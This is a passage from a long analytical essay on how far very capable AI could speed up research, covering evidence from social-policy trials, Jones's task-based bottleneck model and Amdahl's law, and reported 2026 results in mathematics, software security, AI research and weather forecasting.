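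In 2020 Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies. Many that spent money on the health and education of poor children eventually paid for themselves, because the children later paid more tax and needed fewer benefits. The iron law also leaves out programmes that hardly anyone thinks need a trial, such as public pensions. The poverty rate among Americans over 65 fell from about 35% in 1959 to around 10% in recent years, largely because these pensions became more generous. Pensions fit Sarewitz and Nelson's rules rather well, since they work the same way in every town.

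So some social programmes work. Rossi's law is more accurate for programmes that try to change behaviour through training, advice or supervision, and even able designers should expect such programmes to do little at first. Governments also often fail to adopt measures that worked in their own trials, so good results don't necessarily accumulate.

### How 160 teams tried to predict children's lives

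In the Fragile Families Challenge, a large group of experts attempted the same social problem under the same conditions, which rarely happens (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). A long-running study had followed thousands of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also shared six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and asked the researchers to predict these outcomes for the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

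The organisers scored the teams as follows:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions) / (average squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89.

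A simple model did almost as well using the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so combining them hardly helped. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for yes-or-no outcomes are difficult to compare, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. For instance, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. But none of the six scores was high, and with these data, adding more teams would have achieved almost nothing.

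To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. Suppose three children gave the same answers to every question and later had grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. The best prediction for all three is 3, and its average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. If an algorithm predicts 2.5, it adds a *learning error* of 0.5², or 0.25, which brings the total to 0.92. Better analysts could eliminate the 0.25 but not the 0.67.

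The interviews suggested many sources of irreducible error. A boy called Charles in the study had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. No survey at age nine could have recorded these events. Lola did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small. Researchers could have asked about this in a survey but had not thought to.

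Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped. Extra questions reduce irreducible error by distinguishing between people who previously looked alike, but they leave fewer examples of each kind of person to learn from. Just 37 yes-or-no questions have more possible sets of answers than the number of people who have ever lived. So the researchers would also need many more families, or a theory of which questions to ignore. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has such a theory.

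Different data might allow better predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote at age 11. Language models used the essays to predict cognitive ability and later education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or teachers' assessments did. Education over a lifetime may also be easier to predict than grades in a single term.

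The Fragile Families Challenge therefore doesn't show a lack of ability. It is also a poor test of people who can act, because its teams could not collect new data. The interviews suggest that the remaining error comes partly from missing data and partly from events that were unforeseeable when the child was nine, but nobody has measured how much comes from each. People can also sometimes improve an individual's future without predicting it. Foege did not know which Nigerians would have caught smallpox, and a school can help its pupils without knowing which of them will lose a parent.

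### Getting people to the gym

Katherine Milkman and colleagues asked experts to change behaviour rather than predict it. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports a *megastudy*, a very large experiment that tests many ideas at once on the same population. Thirty scientists from 15 American universities worked in small teams to design 53 four-week programmes of text messages, emails and small rewards. The researchers randomly assigned 61,293 members of a gym chain to one of these programmes or a control group.

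About 45% of the programmes clearly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one paid people a few extra cents in shopping credit for coming back after missing a planned workout. Only about four of the 53 programmes (8%) had a clear effect after the four weeks ended, and chance alone would usually produce one or two. Experts failed to predict which programmes would work best.

The economist Jason Collins was less impressed, pointing out in *Megastudy scepticism* (2022) that members in the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week and that even the best programme added only 0.4 visits. With roughly 1,000 people in each group, the study could not reliably tell most programmes apart. On his figures, if all 53 programmes had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best one look about 0.15 to 0.2 visits better than the average. The best programme's true effect is therefore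 probably smaller than 0.4.

Collins also thinks the test was unfair to the forecasters. Because each judged only three programmes, few could compare similar ones. In a later megastudy of 22 messages encouraging vaccination, ordinary people's forecasts matched the results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6, but the forecasts of the scientists who designed the messages did not.

Lack of data was less of an obstacle here because the researchers could produce their own. They learned in one experiment what separate teams might have taken years to find out. With more participants, they could have ranked the programmes more accurately, but the programmes would not have been more effective. The main weakness was the experts' know-how. Thirty capable scientists could freely choose messages and small rewards, and even their best ideas had modest effects that mostly faded. Collins blames the lack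 of a good theory of how people make decisions, and suggests that marketers might have done just as well.

### Replacing persuasion with a drug

Nelson suggested that progress on some social problems might come from replacing a social technique with a physical one, as factories did when machines took over work that managers had needed to coordinate. He used obesity as an example of a medical problem that resembled education, because treatment was hard to separate from the rest of a patient's life.

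Less than twenty years later, nearly 2,000 overweight adults in a trial of the drug semaglutide received counselling on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, those who also took the drug had lost about 15% of their weight, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. Obesity now fits the three rules much better than it did in 2003, because the drug itself causes most of the weight loss, scales can measure the result, and companies have a standard molecule to improve on. Semaglutide doesn't cure obesity, though, because people who stopped taking it regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year.

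This indirectly supports Amodei's claim. The drug came from decades of work on diabetes and gut hormones, not from better ways of persuading people to eat less. Very able researchers might solve more social problems by finding physical fixes than by designing better programmes. But some problems may have no such fix, or people may not want it. Nelson observed that society could make classrooms easier to control and study by giving disruptive children drugs or jailing parents whose children skip school, and that most people would not want to go far in that direction.

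### When ability helps both sides

Many political problems involve opponents who can hire better strategists, whereas a virus can only evolve. Amodei expects AI to improve health but sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace and democracy in the same way, because "human conflict is adversarial" and AI can help both sides. He thinks better propaganda and surveillance may even favour dictators. In his 2026 essay, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring.

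In some contests the two sides' abilities would cancel out, though he does not say this. In a simple model, a side's chance of winning is its ability divided by the total ability of both sides. If a government and its opponents both have an ability of 10, each has a 50% chance. If AI makes both ten times as able, each still has a 50% chance, although they may do more damage. If only one side improves tenfold, its chance rises to 100 / 110, or about 91%, so who gets the extra ability matters much more than how much of it there is.

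Amodei's proposal depends on this kind of inequality. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI and offer the technology's benefits to countries that support the coalition. He also hopes that AI could give dissidents everywhere the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 2000, if dictators can't block it.

Protest movements suggest that an advantage in skill may not last. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% after 2010. Governments had studied the earlier campaigns and learned how to divide and discredit protesters. But their growing skill is only part of the explanation, because Chenoweth gives at least as much weight to changes in the movements, which had become smaller and relied more on street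 demonstrations than on strikes.

Skilled people can sometimes reduce the hostility in a conflict without either side having to lose. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* describes another megastudy, which tested 25 short online exercises on 32,059 Americans. The exercises were meant to reduce hostility between political parties and support for undemocratic behaviour. The most successful ones showed likeable people with different politics discovering what they had in common. Rivals can also work together on a shared goal. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to the WHO's campaign, which an American led.

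## How far the tasks that cannot be sped up limit the whole

Better researchers can often collect missing data and occasionally get a rule changed, but they can't make a cell divide sooner. The fourth premise is that such limits do not cancel the gain from everything that does go faster. How much of the gain remains is partly a matter of arithmetic. Gene Amdahl of IBM described the simplest version in 1967, when he pointed out that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit how much extra processors can speed up the whole.

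Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one processor. Several processors can share 90 minutes of the work, but the other 10 minutes consist of steps that must follow one another. With ten processors the program takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, so it runs about five times as fast. With a thousand it takes just over 10 minutes, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. In general, *Amdahl's law* is

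speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

where s is the share of the work that processors cannot divide and N is the number of processors. As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s. The ten-year project described earlier followed the same rule, since two years of approval limited it to a fivefold speed-up.

Amdahl's law describes one job with a fixed list of steps. A research field has many projects under way at once, and when one kind of work takes fewer resources, researchers can use what they save on another kind. Tasks that cannot be sped up therefore limit a field somewhat less than they limit a single job.

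### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks, such as designing a study, running it and analysing the results. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of AI on the rate of progress then depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Jones calls this last quantity θ (theta), and it enters the model as follows:

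progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount of each task that gets done. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at 1, and a machine raises one of them to 100. If θ = 1, progress is the ordinary average of the two and rises to 50.5. If θ = 0, it is the geometric average and rises to 10. If θ = −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, it is the harmonic average and rises only to 1.98. In that case it would never pass 2, however good the machine became. As θ falls further, progress gets closer to 1 because it depends more on the slower task.

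Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among tasks as well as it can, at given wages and prices. For θ = −1, his equations then imply a simple limit on what infinitely capable AI could achieve:

highest possible speed-up = 1 / u²

where u is the share of today's research spending that goes on tasks AI does not take over. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour, so Jones often assumes that machines account for one third. If they became infinitely good at everything they do now, u would be 2/3. Machine tasks would no longer hold anything back, which speeds up progress 1.5-fold. The third of the budget that used to pay for machines could also go to human tasks, so people could do 1.5 times as much of them. Together these give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

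| AI becomes infinitely good at | u | Highest speed-up | If money and people cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 0.83 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 0.67 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 53% of human tasks | 0.32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 0.07 | 225 | 15 |
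| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 0.23 | 18 | 4.3 |

The figures 1.44, 2.25, 4 and 225 are from Jones. The bottom row and the last column follow from his equations, but the last column leaves out the gain from moving the budget.

A tenfold speed-up requires u to be no more than 1/√10, or about 0.32. Human tasks alone now account for 0.67, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of them. Until it does, getting better at the tasks it already has cannot produce a tenfold speed-up. If machines currently do half of all research tasks, they need to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

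Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself either. If machines took over every human task but were on average no better than today's machines, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold.

Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not produce a tenfold speed-up if more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

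The 225-fold figure assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and buildings also become infinitely productive. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks but only half of what machines and buildings do, the limit falls to 18-fold. With machines and buildings still at half, AI would have to take over about 78% of human tasks, instead of 53%, to reach tenfold.

All these numbers are initial rates of progress per dollar spent, and the gain would shrink later if ideas get harder to find. But society could also spend more on research. In the model, progress rises in proportion to the budget, so a fourfold gain per dollar would become tenfold if spending rose 2.5-fold. Duplicated work, which the model leaves out, would make the real gain smaller, but with enough funding a field could still progress ten times as fast without reaching Jones's threshold.

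### How strongly do weak tasks hold back research?

To make a tenfold speed-up possible, AI has to take over about 30% of human tasks if θ is −0.5 and about 70% if θ is −2.3.

Jones's main evidence comes from research teams. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, used the citations of millions of papers and patents to estimate each person's usual impact, and then examined how teams of people with differing impact performed. A team's impact was usually close to the harmonic average of its members' scores. For scores of 10 and 40, the harmonic average is 16, whereas the ordinary average is 25. Across hundreds of fields, every estimate of θ was negative, and the median was about −1.

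This is good evidence that a weak team member holds back a strong one, but it comes from differences between people. Nobody in the data was a thousand times as productive at one task and no better at the others, which is the case that matters for AI. People also choose their collaborators. A famous professor may give a modest project to a student and save the ambitious one for a famous colleague, which would make weak members seem to hold back their teams more than they do.

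Jones also argues from what computers have already done. He would need a lifetime to solve one large regression, a standard statistical calculation, by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but our understanding of economics has not advanced at nearly that rate. He thinks this strongly suggests a low θ, and makes a similar point about AlphaFold and drug design.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because speeding up a task can also have little effect if the task is a small part of the work. If regression were 1% of economic research, making it a billion times as productive would speed up progress by only about 23%, even at θ = 0. But computers have sped up many tasks besides regression, so small shares probably don't explain everything.

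Better evidence about machines comes from what businesses pay for computing. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing has become vastly cheaper. (This is Charles Jones, another growth economist.) If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. A negative θ predicts a falling share, though these figures cover the whole economy and not research in particular.

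θ is probably negative, but its value for a field transformed by AI is much less certain than a single number like −1 implies.

### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Faster research in some fields may not raise living standards by nearly as much, because the economy has bottlenecks of its own. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each research field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Similarly, someone whose cancer is cured can still get dementia, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

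The second bottleneck matters less for Amodei's claim, since a cure for one cancer is a success even if average lifespan barely changes. Modest increases in growth also compound over time. If productivity growth rose 1.44-fold, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

Jones and Tonetti looked for these bottlenecks in American history. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But if machines had kept improving while doing only the tasks they already did in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, which supports Benjamin Jones's view that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at a few of them.

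The estimate is rough because nobody had measured how many tasks were automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks and estimate when machines took them over. If automation happened half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the support for the argument.

If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth rises slowly, from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Charles Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In this fast case, growth eventually becomes explosive unless people must always do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth ends up at only 0.5% a year.

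For convenience, these simulations assume that research is as easy to automate as the rest of the economy. But AI might take over designing experiments long before it can repair roofs. If so, the simulations underestimate the pace of discovery in the early years, even if they are right about living standards. Charles Jones's working paper of the same name suggests they could instead overestimate it, because computers can invert a matrix very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This bottleneck is less likely to last than a slow experiment, since AI can also learn to choose hypotheses.

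### Intelligence and physical capacity

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) divide production into an intelligence part, which anyone could do remotely, and a physical part, which needs bodies, equipment or someone's presence. The division is between thinking and acting rather than between people and machines. Surgery counts as physical even though it takes a great deal of thought. The two parts are complements, so if physical capacity stays fixed, adding intelligence helps less and less, and output approaches a limit.

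In *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the paper, Kording gives the example of a baseball player. A better brain would predict the ball's path more accurately, but the player's arm would move no faster, so some balls would still be out of reach.

Kording and Marinescu call this limit saturation, and a field may still be far below it. For example, if intelligence and physical capacity count equally and θ = −1, unlimited intelligence can at most double output. A laboratory that wastes half its equipment on badly designed experiments might roughly double its output, while a well-run one would gain less.

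Several findings show that returns to intelligence have often been limited, but they are less clear about the cause. A famous study of gifted children in California turned away two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low, but that may only show that IQ tests measure scientific ability poorly. The computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth, and workers who used chatbots in a Danish study saved about 3% of their time. Slow reorganisation could explain much of both results, and the chatbots were far weaker than current AI.

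The model treats physical capacity as nearly fixed because it grows so much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. Treating physical capacity as nearly fixed is a reasonable simplification for a few years. Over longer periods, intelligence can be used to build more physical capacity, or to replace a physical task with a virtual one, as when researchers predict a protein's structure instead of measuring it. Kording and Marinescu accept that such replacements would loosen the limit.

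People disagree about how soon robots could do general physical work. A reader of Kording's post suggested that a lack of intelligence is mainly what holds robots back, so very capable AI would soon improve them too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) instead attributes the delay to fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and predicts that robots will match a typical person at such work around the end of this decade. It interprets the slower forecast by Jones and Tonetti as implying that this will happen in the 2040s or later, and says this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

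Capable robots could run laboratories day and night and take over a large share of human tasks, but a mouse would still take as long to age. The blog Bayesian Investor therefore goes too far, in the case of research, when it adds that the strength of bottlenecks stops mattering once human labour is no longer the limiting factor. The blog itself predicts that other limits, such as energy, will remain.

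### Could new ideas be the bottleneck?

Thinking can also involve steps that must happen in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a project into many small decisions. AI handles the routine ones, while a person must handle the new ones and check and correct some of the work. If a fixed share of decisions is new, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but the total still grows with the size of the project.

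Coordination limits the speedup further. In one of Liang's examples, which uses illustrative numbers, AI cuts the human work in a project by 90%. The shortest time in which a team can finish the project falls only from 100 units to about 55, because people who produce more also have more of one another's work to fit together.

Liang uses the model to interpret Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology within five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of new insights that can't be sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold, so a century of progress would take at least ten years. For it to take five, the chain could make up no more than 5% of the work. Nobody has measured the real share, so the model's match with Amodei's forecast isn't evidence that either is right.

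The model's conclusion is also largely built into its assumptions. Liang openly describes the proportional growth of human effort as "essentially bookkeeping", and explains what would break this proportionality. An AI that learned during a project would find fewer and fewer decisions new. Automatic checking, which is possible for mathematical proofs, would save people much of that work. Most of the supporting evidence comes from programming tools of 2025 and earlier. AI has since produced new results in mathematics, which suggests that it can also supply some of the insights.

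Insights that must come one after another can still come faster than human speed. Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person, the top of Amodei's range, could get through a chain of insights that would take a person a year in a few days. A chain of thoughts therefore limits progress much less than a chain of experiments, unless each new thought depends on an experimental result.

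### When researchers change the list of tasks

All these models start with a fixed list of tasks, but good researchers often find ways to skip tasks. Apollo engineers skipped whole rounds of test flights, and leukaemia doctors learned to predict relapses from a test in the first weeks of treatment. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method as a better way of doing an old task, such as ploughing with a tractor instead of an ox. That covers many cases, but in their model new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that people have strong incentives to aim their inventions at whichever task is the bottleneck.

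This could greatly change Benjamin Jones's results. Suppose AI is infinitely good at all machine tasks and a quarter of human ones, so the limit is fourfold. If researchers then found ways to avoid half of the remaining human tasks, u would fall from 1/2 to 1/4 and the limit would rise to 16-fold.

But new methods take time to invent and test, and they can create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comments on particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations but people still do a large share of the important tasks.

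Coey also points out that people and AI may do a task together, while both Joneses' models assume that each task is done by only one of them. A technician who follows an AI's instructions might make fewer mistakes and finish sooner. If people became twice as productive at the tasks they kept, Benjamin Jones's limit would rise from 2.25-fold to 4.5-fold. These productivity gains could come quite early, since they need no new robots or buildings.

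Jones's calculation already accounts for another common objection, that money will flow to the bottleneck. If anything, he may overstate how much this helps, because he assumes that a laboratory can hire as many people as it wants at the current wage. Training experimental scientists and building specialised laboratories both take years. For fields that depend on them, the last column of the table is probably a better guide to the first few years. In that column, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 85% of human tasks as well as everything machines do.

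Over five to ten years, funding can shift, people can retrain and researchers can replace some of the slowest methods, so limits calculated from today's tasks become less informative. The exact value of θ also matters less as fewer slow tasks remain. Fields such as mathematics don't need most of these changes because they have few physical tasks.

Adding researchers does not by itself shorten steps that depend on the passage of time. Running more five-year studies at once increases what a field learns, but each result still takes five years until someone finds a reliable early sign of what the study will show.

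## What has happened in fields where AI added research effort

Benjamin Jones's model predicts that AI will speed up fields that rely on reasoning alone much more than fields that depend on experiments. The years 2025 and 2026 offer a first test of this prediction, because AI systems capable of research-level reasoning became cheap and plentiful while the supply of laboratories, telescopes and patients hardly changed. The test is rough because AI companies aimed their systems at some fields far more than others.

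### Mathematics

Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, has changed the most. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur, which depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis states that they are all on its centre line, at 1/2. Six weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had proved that none lies beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Until then, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026), nobody had excluded more than a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip.

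There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result guarantees that the standard estimate of this count is off by at most about 100 trillion, and the November result lowers that limit to about 100 million.

To measure the wider change, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in about six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any earlier year was four. The pace rose from less than one a year to 64 a year, a more than sixtyfold increase.

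This probably overstates the change in mathematics as a whole. AI companies had good reason to try famous problems first, and solving 64 a year would soon exhaust a list of 100. Baselines are also hard to measure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those solutions were years old and had only been rediscovered. Still, no plausible correction would reduce the sixtyfold change to less than tenfold, the threshold for a drastic change.

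Among the 300 most-discussed problems, only about a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, which settle a conjecture without requiring a general proof. The share among human results over the past decade was about a quarter.

### How often AI failed

Successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

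A much larger OpenAI release, on 6 October, did include that information. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, it claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in research mathematics. For 42% of the problems, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

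An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. The model made about 11 attempts for each success. If failures cost as much as successes, each result cost $1,000 to $11,000, about what a mathematician might earn in a few weeks. The zeta result probably took much more computing.

More than 3,600 of the problems yielded nothing, so returns clearly diminish at some point. But three hours is a short time to spend on a research problem, and the October failures do not establish a fixed limit. The model got only part of the way to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and another company's model finished the proof in November. Some of the remaining problems may need theories that nobody has invented, and a few may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms.

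### Why so much was left to find

The 2026 results rule out the possibility that mathematics was close to saturated, at least for research effort of this kind. That had been a reasonable view, because many of the ablest people in history had worked on mathematics for centuries, and the arrival of more than 300 Soviet mathematicians hardly raised American output. The results also support the view that the Soviet émigrés were limited by a shortage of jobs and journal pages, rather than of theorems left to prove.

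Mathematicians' first reactions suggest that finding new uses for known methods was part of what had been missing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics and which he had used in a few unexpected places. OpenAI's model used the same trick, and Sauer's own paper, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". The zeta proof also relied heavily on existing work, and its paper describes the main contribution as making two known methods compatible.

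Two examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that many answers could have been found with known methods, and that no single person knew enough of those methods or had the patience to try them all. Predicting protein structures was a similar problem, because the archive had held much of the necessary information for years before AlphaFold used it. A large group of researchers who have read everything should do best on problems like these.

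The results have not yet led to new technology. One of the October papers gives a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in signal processing. But the improvement is so small that the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use it soon. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. He has no doubt that some practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases, but that could take a long time.

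### Software and algorithms

Work that fits inside a computer has not sped up everywhere. METR, a group that tests AI systems, collected public records of discoveries up to August 2026 in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The sharpest rise was in security flaws that people report in software:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
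| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold |

The last column assumes the year's pace so far will continue. The number of serious flaws generally rose less than the number of minor ones, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only about 10% in half a year. Finding ten times as many flaws therefore doesn't mean ten times as much progress in security, though attackers may take a while to exploit the new ones.

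Records for the *degree–diameter problem* have also been broken quickly. The problem is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 versions of the problem. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) counts 192 new records between January and early October, in 80 of the 126 versions. Reporting in earlier years was incomplete, so some of the increase over those years may not be real.

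Yet METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving by about 50 rating points a year. The best proven limit on the speed of multiplying very large matrices last improved in 2024, by a tiny amount and without AI. Checking a chess program is almost as automatic as checking a proof, so the need for physical experiments can't explain this difference.

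*How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests several reasons why some fields sped up more than others. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve chess programs. AI may be better at some kinds of problem than others, and companies may keep useful algorithms secret. Mature algorithms may also have little room left to improve, since some of these measures have hard limits. Nobody yet knows how much each reason matters. Jones's distinction between thinking and physical work therefore gives a useful first guess about which fields will speed up, but it does not predict everything.

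### AI research

AI researchers need experiments, but they can run them on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what happened when one company's researchers got powerful AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of work by the research staff. The median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost more than $600 at public prices. Researchers were writing code faster, and those who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

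The company does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers. It had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Agents also needed help. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

If an agent's day of work is worth as much as a researcher's, research effort is 4.1 times what it would be without agents. If λ = 0.5, so that progress grows with the square root of effort, a rough calculation gives progress that is only about twice as fast at first. The speedup could be smaller if computing power is the bottleneck.

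In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in training the Gemini model run 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, evidently because the calculation took up only about 5% of it. Measuring progress by the speed of that calculation would therefore greatly overstate how much sooner the next Gemini would be ready.

Public measures of progress in AI research look similar. In one long-running contest, programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. They have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but METR found only five contributions credited to AI, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total. Progress has been steadier since September 2025, perhaps because some people used AI without saying so.

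These records may miss the most important work, because AI companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of its Fable 5 model helps people build frontier AI. So the public evidence is consistent with a modest speed-up but can't rule out a large one inside the companies.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters, unlike Alzheimer's researchers, had decades of good data on exactly what they wanted to predict. The European weather centre, ECMWF, keeps a reconstruction of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. An AI model can learn from this archive how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, without calculating the physics. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the centre's leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures in its test and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a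 minute.

Hurricanes were harder to predict because they are rare and small compared with most weather systems. DeepMind trained a later model on the general archive and on records of nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were about as accurate as the best physics-based ensemble's forecasts at three and a half days, a gain that had often taken forecasters more than a decade.

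The model then did well at forecasting new storms. According to preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the main American physics model. The American model had a poor season, so this comparison overstates the AI's advantage.

A small team made this large gain quickly because governments had already paid for the satellites, balloons and archives. The AI models also must start from a description of today's weather, which usually comes from a physics-based system. Because weather is chaotic, further gains of the same size will probably be harder to achieve.

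### Robots in the laboratory

In biology and chemistry, AI can suggest an idea much faster than anyone can test it. In 2025 Google asked its Co-Scientist system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had worked on for about a decade. Within two days the system proposed the explanation that the group had reached but not yet published. The system had a good deal of help from the group's earlier papers, which contained important parts of the answer. The group had also spent most of the decade on experiments, which Co-Scientist did not have to do. DeBardeleben notes that experts chose which of the system's other suggestions to test in the laboratory.

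Robots can take over some of the testing. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. Its best mixture was six times as active as the one it started with.

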